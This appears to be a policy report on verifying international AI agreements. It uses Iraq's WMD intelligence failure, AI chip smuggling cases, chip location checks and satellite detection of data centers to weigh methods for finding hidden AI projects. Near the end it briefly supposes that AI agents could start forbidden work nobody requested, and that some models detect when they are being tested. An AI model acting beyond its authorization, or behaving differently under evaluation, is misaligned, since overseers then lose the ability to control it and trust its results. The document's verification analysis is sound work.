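The claim about biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The defense officials who distributed the reports did not try to check his reliability, because they thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether his story was technically plausible, but not whether he had seen what he described.

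Several people had doubts about him:

- An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover. He also spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
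- In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said.
- In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service that was handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be a fabricator. The representative added that his service would deny this if anyone asked officially.

CIA officials argued about Curveball at a meeting on 19 December 2002. An officer from the division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service said nobody had properly checked him. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, and his summary played down the doubts.

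Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, beforehand, but McLaughlin does not remember it. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* describes a late telephone warning to the CIA's director, George Tenet, who reportedly answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet did not remember that warning either.

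The October estimate cited several sources for its claim about mobile laboratories, but the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each. One of them later retracted his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but had never withdrawn his report, so it reappeared in the estimate and in Powell's speech. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that at first seemed to support Curveball's account, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

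### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, while a new UN body, the Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), looked for biological and chemical weapons and banned missiles. Hans Blix, a former director general of the IAEA, led UNMOVIC. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites and 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites. In late February, UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it had given no notice of any inspection and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where inspectors were going.

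On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program. They had checked buildings that satellite images showed as new or rebuilt since 1998, and found no nuclear work there. They had also read Iraq's design papers, purchasing records and committee minutes for the rockets, which explained why the tube specifications had changed. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have been able to adapt them. It was still investigating Iraq's plans to make magnets.

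Inspectors also learned that Iraq's industry had decayed. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) says that less than a third of the former centrifuge staff were still at the company that had taken over their group. This was useful evidence because a new program would have needed people as well as tubes.

Blix's findings were less conclusive. His teams had looked for mobile weapons laboratories but found only things like food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment. They had searched several places with ground-penetrating radar and found no hidden weapons plant. They had also determined that one type of missile Iraq had declared exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq had started destroying those missiles. But they could not account for all the weapons Iraq had made before 1991. Blix said resolving the main questions would take "months",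 according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003).

### Why Washington discounted the findings

Powell replied at the same meeting that the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq in 1991, shortly before the country's secret program came to light. He also said that a European country's experts considered the tube specifications too precise for rockets. Above all, he argued that Iraq had to show it had disarmed, as South Africa had done, and that inspectors did not have to find the weapons. He thought Iraq was cooperating only because an army stood on its border.

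Some of this was reasonable. Blix also thought that outside pressure might explain why access had improved, and the IAEA had missed the earlier program. But that failure was a poor guide to how much the new inspections would miss, because the earlier inspectors had been limited to declared buildings. The 2003 inspectors could enter any site without warning, including presidential compounds, and they had years of information about Iraq's scientists and factories.

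American analysts also treated unsuccessful searches as evidence of concealment. A CIA memo on the mobile laboratories said that "years of fruitless searches" by earlier inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". Under this reasoning, a search that found nothing could not count as evidence that the laboratories did not exist.

Inspectors had asked governments for better information about where to look. The IAEA says that it received more toward the end, but that the information was still limited. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

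### How much the reports were worth

A simple calculation shows why it mattered that so much of the evidence came from so few sources. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that Iraq has banned weapons and then reads three reports, each three times likelier to appear if the weapons exist than if they do not. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96 percent

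If all three come from the same source, the second and third add no evidence, and the odds are only 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

Inspectors now search the country and find nothing. Suppose they would miss real weapons 40 percent of the time. If there are no weapons, they are certain to find nothing, so the result multiplies the odds that Iraq has weapons by 0.4.

| | Three independent reports | Three reports from one source |
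|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 27 to 1 (96 percent) | 3 to 1 (75 percent) |
| After finding nothing | 10.8 to 1 (92 percent) | 1.2 to 1 (55 percent) |

An analyst who wrongly treats the reports as independent barely changes his mind after the search. One who knows they share a source ends up with a probability only slightly above 50 percent. If he also learns that the source is a fabricator, only the search counts as evidence, and the probability falls to 29 percent.

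These numbers are only illustrative, but the agencies did make this kind of mistake. The three Niger reports all came from one set of forgeries, and the nearly 100 Curveball reports came from one man. According to the commission, the president's daily intelligence briefing made the problem worse because frequent articles on a subject looked like confirmation even when they had the same source.

The analyst's other assumptions matter too. If he thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would miss them 95 percent of the time, an empty search lowers his estimate only from 75 to 74 percent. If he starts out 90 percent sure because of Iraq's past behavior, he will be 92 percent sure after he hears from one source and the search finds nothing.

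### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Iraq destroyed its remaining biological and chemical weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, hoping to conceal how much it had made. As a result, it could not later prove how much it had destroyed.

The R-400, a bomb that Iraq had filled with germ and chemical agents, shows the difficulty. Iraq first said it had made 1,200, then 1,550. In early 2003 it dug up a site where it said it had destroyed some, and found eight complete bombs and many fragments. Even if inspectors could count the bombs destroyed there, they needed a reliable production figure before they could say that none were left. Iraq gave them few new documents about its old weapons, whereas South Africa could show its enrichment records. Blix suspected that more documents existed, since Iraq could name many of the people who had taken part in the destruction.

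Witnesses could not easily account for the missing weapons. UN inspectors had requested 54 private interviews but obtained only 14, according to the Arms Control Association, and Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, said that fear of the regime affected the credibility of all the interviews. His inspectors had not shortened the list of missing weapons, but he warned that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that something exists just because nobody can account for it.

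*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) explains why Iraq found it so hard to fully disclose its past weapons programs. Each new admission confirmed that Iraq had lied before, which made other countries less likely to lift the sanctions. Continued denial also kept the sanctions in place, so Saddam Hussein had little to gain from either choice, especially if he doubted that Washington would ever accept a full account.

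Saddam also had trouble getting officials to carry out his decisions. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* reports that he ordered them to cooperate fully with inspectors in August 1995, but many kept acting as if they had something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer also describes disagreements within the Iraqi state over what to disclose. An official who had spent years hiding documents might reasonably fear punishment for producing them. Only a few of Saddam's advisers knew about some of the decisions to end the programs, so others could not have given inspectors a complete account even if they had wanted to. In transcripts captured after the invasion, Iraqi leaders wondered whether inspectors would "roam for 50 years" looking for weapons that did not exist.

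To outsiders, Iraq was acting much like a government with weapons to hide. A state that scrapped AI chips to comply with an agreement could later face the same suspicion, unless inspectors had counted the chips first and watched them being destroyed.

### Political pressure or analytic error

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' assessments, and every analyst it asked denied altering a judgment for that reason. But analysts have a motive to deny this, and they may not notice how the mood around them affects what they question. The Energy Department analyst who worked on the October estimate said his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

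The commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that without such an inquiry, nobody could tell whether the agencies needed to be pushed more from above or had already been pushed too much.

In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee examined what officials had said in public. Its chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, said they had presented intelligence "as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent". Tyler Drumheller, a former senior CIA officer, said the White House had ignored information from Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, that Iraq had no active weapons programs. Condoleezza Rice, who became secretary of state in 2005, reportedly answered that Sabri was a single source whose story nobody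 could corroborate. That was a fair reason for caution about Sabri, but it applied equally to Curveball.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), puts more weight on analytic error. He notes that foreign services under less pressure also believed Iraq had banned weapons, and that American analysts resisted claims of close ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda despite strong political pressure to accept them. He thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq's past behavior made it plausible that it still had banned weapons, even without the evidence from Curveball and the tubes.

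The timing supports Jervis's account of how the mistake began. Analysts had accepted Curveball's story by the spring of 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA had concluded in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges. But the original errors cannot explain why officials spoke with more certainty than the evidence allowed, or why they did not wait for more inspections. By March 2003 the IAEA had answered the main questions about the tubes and exposed the Niger letters as forgeries, and Blix had asked for months more to work on the remaining questions. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

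## Smuggled AI chips: what enforcement has found and missed

The smuggling of AI chips into China is the closest existing example of how a country might secretly acquire computing power. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that smugglers want. Smugglers usually buy through firms in other countries, much as the Khan network routed centrifuge parts through Dubai.

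China never promised to do without these chips, and selling them there is legal, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. A government hiding an AI project in breach of a treaty could silence or avoid the dealers, and it wouldn't need to make a profit. But treaty inspectors might be able to enter Chinese data centers, which American officials cannot do. Those officials can police the sellers and shipping routes, but they rarely see who ends up with the chips.

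### How many chips got through

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

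The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips in cases that prosecutors or journalists had described, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 43 percent of the median. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that amount. One involves $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro, a California manufacturer (141,000 H100-equivalents). The other involves chips that seem to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000). No court has ruled on either case.

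Epoch then adjusted for false or overstated allegations and for unreported smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has been reported, partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. The study's text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for this share, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that share. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints and adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for unreliable reports leaves 153,000, and dividing by the share detected gives the total:

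| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 610,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

Epoch's own simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives a similar range and a median of about 530,000.

The second estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Averaging the two estimates produces a narrower range than either alone, but this is justified only if their errors are independent. They may not be, because both estimates use some of the same cases reported by journalists.

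Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers also found 132 online listings for restricted chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several dealers could be advertising the same chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added a projection for 2025 and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch also used parts of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

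According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has. Whether this is right depends largely on the two big cases. The traced chips equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself if both cases hold up in full, but less than 3 percent, or about 30,000 H100-equivalents, if both collapse.

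Nvidia also told The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled products is a "nonstarter", since the company does not support or repair them. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, agrees that small smuggling rings are unlikely to supply the clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more that the most advanced AI needs. But he thinks they could supply research institutes or military users, who need fewer chips.

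### Where the leads came from

The biggest case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against a co-founder of Super Micro and two associates. The Department of Justice says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of these were then sent to China. Prosecutors quantified only part of the shipments to China, at least $510 million of servers in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says it is a victim, according to Fortune (2026).

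The department does not say what first alerted investigators. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits as the customer's orders grew, but the defendants worked to get the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, then reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

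Switching on a random sample of the machines would have exposed the replicas. The indictment also says that the customer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. An analyst could have noticed that without visiting the warehouse, though the defendants allegedly produced false leases to hide it.

Investigators in Texas had clearer leads. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes a ring that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A Houston businessman and his company have pleaded guilty, while two other men have pleaded not guilty. According to The Wire China's account of the court papers, the first shipment reached Hong Kong with little trouble. Commerce Department agents detained the second shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, but the ring changed its methods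 and continued.

In May, agents "received information" about China-bound chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later they sent an undercover agent there, and soon afterwards removed the chips. An export check had interrupted the ring, but a tip led to its breakup. The businessman had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips, but Epoch counts only 1,776 as having reached China. The dollar value of a case can thus greatly exceed the value of the chips that got through.

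Suppliers can also stop a deal before anything ships. In October 2023 a buyer ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The seller became suspicious when the buyer asked it to copy someone from a Chinese company on their emails. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through. Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. A more careful buyer might not have made the seller suspicious, but would still have needed a customer the chipmaker could verify.

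The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 because of its own monitoring of possible chip diversion. The main public evidence resembles a nuclear material balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, or somewhere Nvidia did not check. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

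| Case | Start | First known lead | Confirmation | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | 2024 | Company's holds and audits, by August 2025 | Not yet tested at trial | March 2026 |
| Texas ring | October 2024 | Detained shipment, February 2025 | Undercover operation, May 2025, and guilty pleas in October | December 2025 |
| Order for Thailand | May 2023 | Questions from the seller, January 2024 | Not yet tested at trial | March 2026 |
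| Megaspeed | Not established | Commerce Department monitoring, 2024 | None | Press reports, by October 2025 |

Journalists found much of this trade before prosecutors described it. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House committee in 2025 that reporters from The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. In December 2024, The Information reported that smugglers were copying serial numbers onto other machines to deceive inspectors, so officials had a year's public warning of such tricks before they inspected Super Micro's customer.

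Trade statistics have been more useful for estimating the scale of smuggling than for finding smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, although trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons. This method works only because Chinese customs recorded the arrivals, and a government hiding an AI project could stop publishing such figures.

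The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS, 2026) searched trade records for mentions of restricted chips and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of what Super Micro's customer bought. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

### What the enforcers can do

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the chip rules. The two departments' joint statement reports 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, but not the number of BIS agents or overseas checks. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the six investigations reflect how much smuggling there is or how many people are looking for it. According to The Wire China, BIS has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025.

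Overseas checks have also come late. BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, the year after they opened their investigation. The inspection of Super Micro's customer took place about seven months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China.

A lead does not necessarily stop shipments either. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the Times as also reporting that the Commerce investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Justice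 took over the case after the June visit.

Paying informants might produce more leads. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to create a whistleblower program for chip smuggling, but it has not become law (NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026)). Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied the trade, told The Wire China that the person who reported the Texas ring did so "out of the goodness of their heart". Many people could be able to report a smuggling ring, since it needs brokers, warehouse workers and drivers. A state project could use fewer outsiders and threaten them with something more serious than losing their fee.

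### Checking where a chip is

Chips could also help show where they are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept on-site audits, certifications by American companies, or "ping-based" checks.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

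maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but never closer. A chip in Shanghai therefore could not appear to be in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometers away, unless someone had copied its key to a machine near Singapore.

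Infobae reports that MIT Technology Review judged this the hardest of the three options to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found it the cheapest. But it works only while the chip is connected. If a smuggler keeps a chip offline, the missing responses give investigators a lead but don't show where the chip went.

The chip industry's trade group, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and it has objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, which supports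 the bill, the Center for AI Safety says the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. That answers the fear that the US government could turn off customers' chips, but tracking software could still have flaws that an attacker might exploit.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the covered chips are probably around 1 percent of the total.

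Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. If the act becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to write the rules. Those rules would do little to locate chips that smugglers have already moved and keep offline.

Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allowed when the study appeared. On 16 November BIS announced a rule restricting such remote access. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, suppliers will need a license if they know that a data center will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China. To enforce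 the rule, officials will need customer records as well as the locations of the chips.

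## What a hidden AI project would reveal

A government that has acquired AI chips still has to house, power and cool them, and find people to run them. Each of these needs can reveal a project, although the signs get much fainter as the number of chips falls.

### What 100,000 chips look like

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. The chips use 700 watts each, or 70 megawatts in total, and other equipment uses the rest. The world's leading data centers had about this many chips in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Newer chips do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's current figures, the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, with 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment.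 At that rate, computing equipment with the capacity of 100,000 H100s would now need about 85 megawatts.

Construction would probably be the earliest visible sign. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to operation at 18 to 30 months. During that time, satellites can photograph cleared land, foundations, steel frames and cooling equipment. In April 2025, the builder of a 100-megawatt data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, so the announcement was probably premature.

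Once the site is finished, an analyst can look for three features that Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. At a Google data center in Omaha, seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, can together remove about 210 megawatts of heat. A 130-megawatt site would need about five such towers.

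The site would draw a steady load from the grid, equal to the demand of roughly 120,000 American homes, and would need transmission lines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. They suggest that inspectors visit every smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data center. The visits would matter because a large power supply does not show what a plant is for, as was the case at Tarmiya in Iraq.

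### What 10,000 chips look like

A tenth as many chips draw about 13 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that they would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. From above, the cooling equipment would look too big for the building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

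In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image-recognition program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single analysis. Also, nobody was trying to hide the buildings in the test.

A 13-megawatt load is less distinctive. The local utility would notice it, but between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and large hospital campuses can also draw that much around the clock. A foreign analyst would need the utility's records even to detect the load.

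Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a supermarket or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. They think outsiders also cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is deliberately hiding its sites.

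Whether such small clusters matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its figures assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so:

time to reach the limit in seconds = limit ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher.

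| H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.13 megawatts | 4 months | 317 years |

Anyone trying to break the higher limit quickly would need a cluster big enough to see from space, but a cluster that satellites would probably miss could break the lower limit about thirty times a year.

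The higher limit would not stay adequate for long. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over six years it would take only 10²⁴ operations to train an AI system as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ today.

### Epoch AI's satellite survey

Epoch AI has been testing how well outsiders can find and measure AI data centers. Its survey began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later the survey covered 96 sites, and Epoch AI estimated that they held 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent.

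The researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news story or another database, and then look at satellite images. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and identified the buildings by matching them to an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

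The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. American analysts had the same difficulty with Syria's reactor, which they spotted only after other intelligence had pointed them to the region.

Epoch's researchers estimate a site's power consumption by counting the cooling units and their fans and estimating how much heat the equipment can remove. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an Epoch researcher says they focus on cooling because it is such a useful clue to power. The researchers then estimate the number of chips from the power, usually guessing the type of chip from what the owner has been buying.

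Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using those same cases, so the errors at an unfamiliar site could be larger. Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause worse errors. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

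Even an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 leaves room to cheat. If a state declared 100,000 chips at a site that held 135,000, satellite images might not reveal the difference.

Much of the capacity missing from Epoch's survey is missing because the survey concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, not because it is hidden. But Epoch also expects to miss sites too obscure to appear in the news or databases, and it says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch expects that design to become less practical as equipment packs more power into the same space. Even at sites it has measured well, Epoch often cannot tell who is using the chips.

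The survey is an easier test than verifying a treaty would be, since most of these companies apply for permits and announce their plans. But intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch can rent, and they can intercept communications.

Chip sales offer another way to estimate what is missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. This is a crude version of a nuclear material balance, with a gap of about 5 percent, compared with Cochran's figure of 0.5 to 1 percent for reprocessing plants. A million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Smuggling into China could explain much of the gap.

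### People and finished models

A secret project would also need staff. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI systems, few enough that governments could interview them or watch for unexplained job changes. Builders, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers would also know about parts of the project.

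Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect a secret project. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and offering asylum to their families. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a project with a large staff may still not leak early, as the long wait for a defector from Biopreparat showed.

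AI companies are also trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, a secret project could do without most of its scientists, and fewer people would be able to report it.

A finished model might reveal the project if it were much more capable than the agreement should have allowed. But evaluators would need access to the model, which a secret project would not give them. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them. Scher therefore treats a surprising test result as a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

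### How AI work differs from nuclear work

Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric in Iran even after Iran had renovated the building. A training run leaves no such residue. Inspectors who reached a data center a month after a run ended would see the same machines whether the run had been legal or not, and the operator could have deleted the logs. The inspectors would need a trustworthy record made while the chips were running.

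Finding the chips would not prove much either, because companies use the same kinds of chips for lawful work. Most data centers may not contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to computing other than AI.

A state could also do forbidden work at a declared site. Scher and Thiergart describe a check called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors rerun some of the work to confirm it. The inspectors then check that the unaccounted chip time is too little for a forbidden run. How well this works depends heavily on the compute limit for a run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If inspectors could not account for 1 percent of that, the operator could have completed thirty runs at the 10²⁴ limit, but only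 3 percent of a run at the 10²⁷ limit.

An operator might not know what its own systems had done. AI agents on a company's cluster could begin forbidden work that nobody there had asked for, and if an inspector questioned the staff before anyone noticed, they could sincerely deny it. Interviews and lie detectors cannot catch a false statement that the speaker believes, so a record of what the agents did would be better evidence than the company's assurances.

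Research is even harder to detect, because some of it needs very few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Eight such chips draw about as much power as a few household ovens, and Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

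To improve the best systems, such a small group would eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group that used one of those clusters would then risk exposure. The review would not help against a state that also had a large hidden cluster.

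### Where three proposals disagree

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding data centers. They note that fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, and that spreading work over many sites makes it harder to detect. They also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification. Three of them monitor what chips are doing, using security features built into the chip, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement.

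The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives satellites a bigger role. It rates each method by the size of cluster that method could help another country find.

| | Chip tracking | Insiders | Finding sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | The main method | Likely to be effective | Worth doing, but unreliable against a state |
| Baker and colleagues | Monitoring of chip use is promising but needs years of development | Available soonest, but effectiveness is unclear | A supplement |
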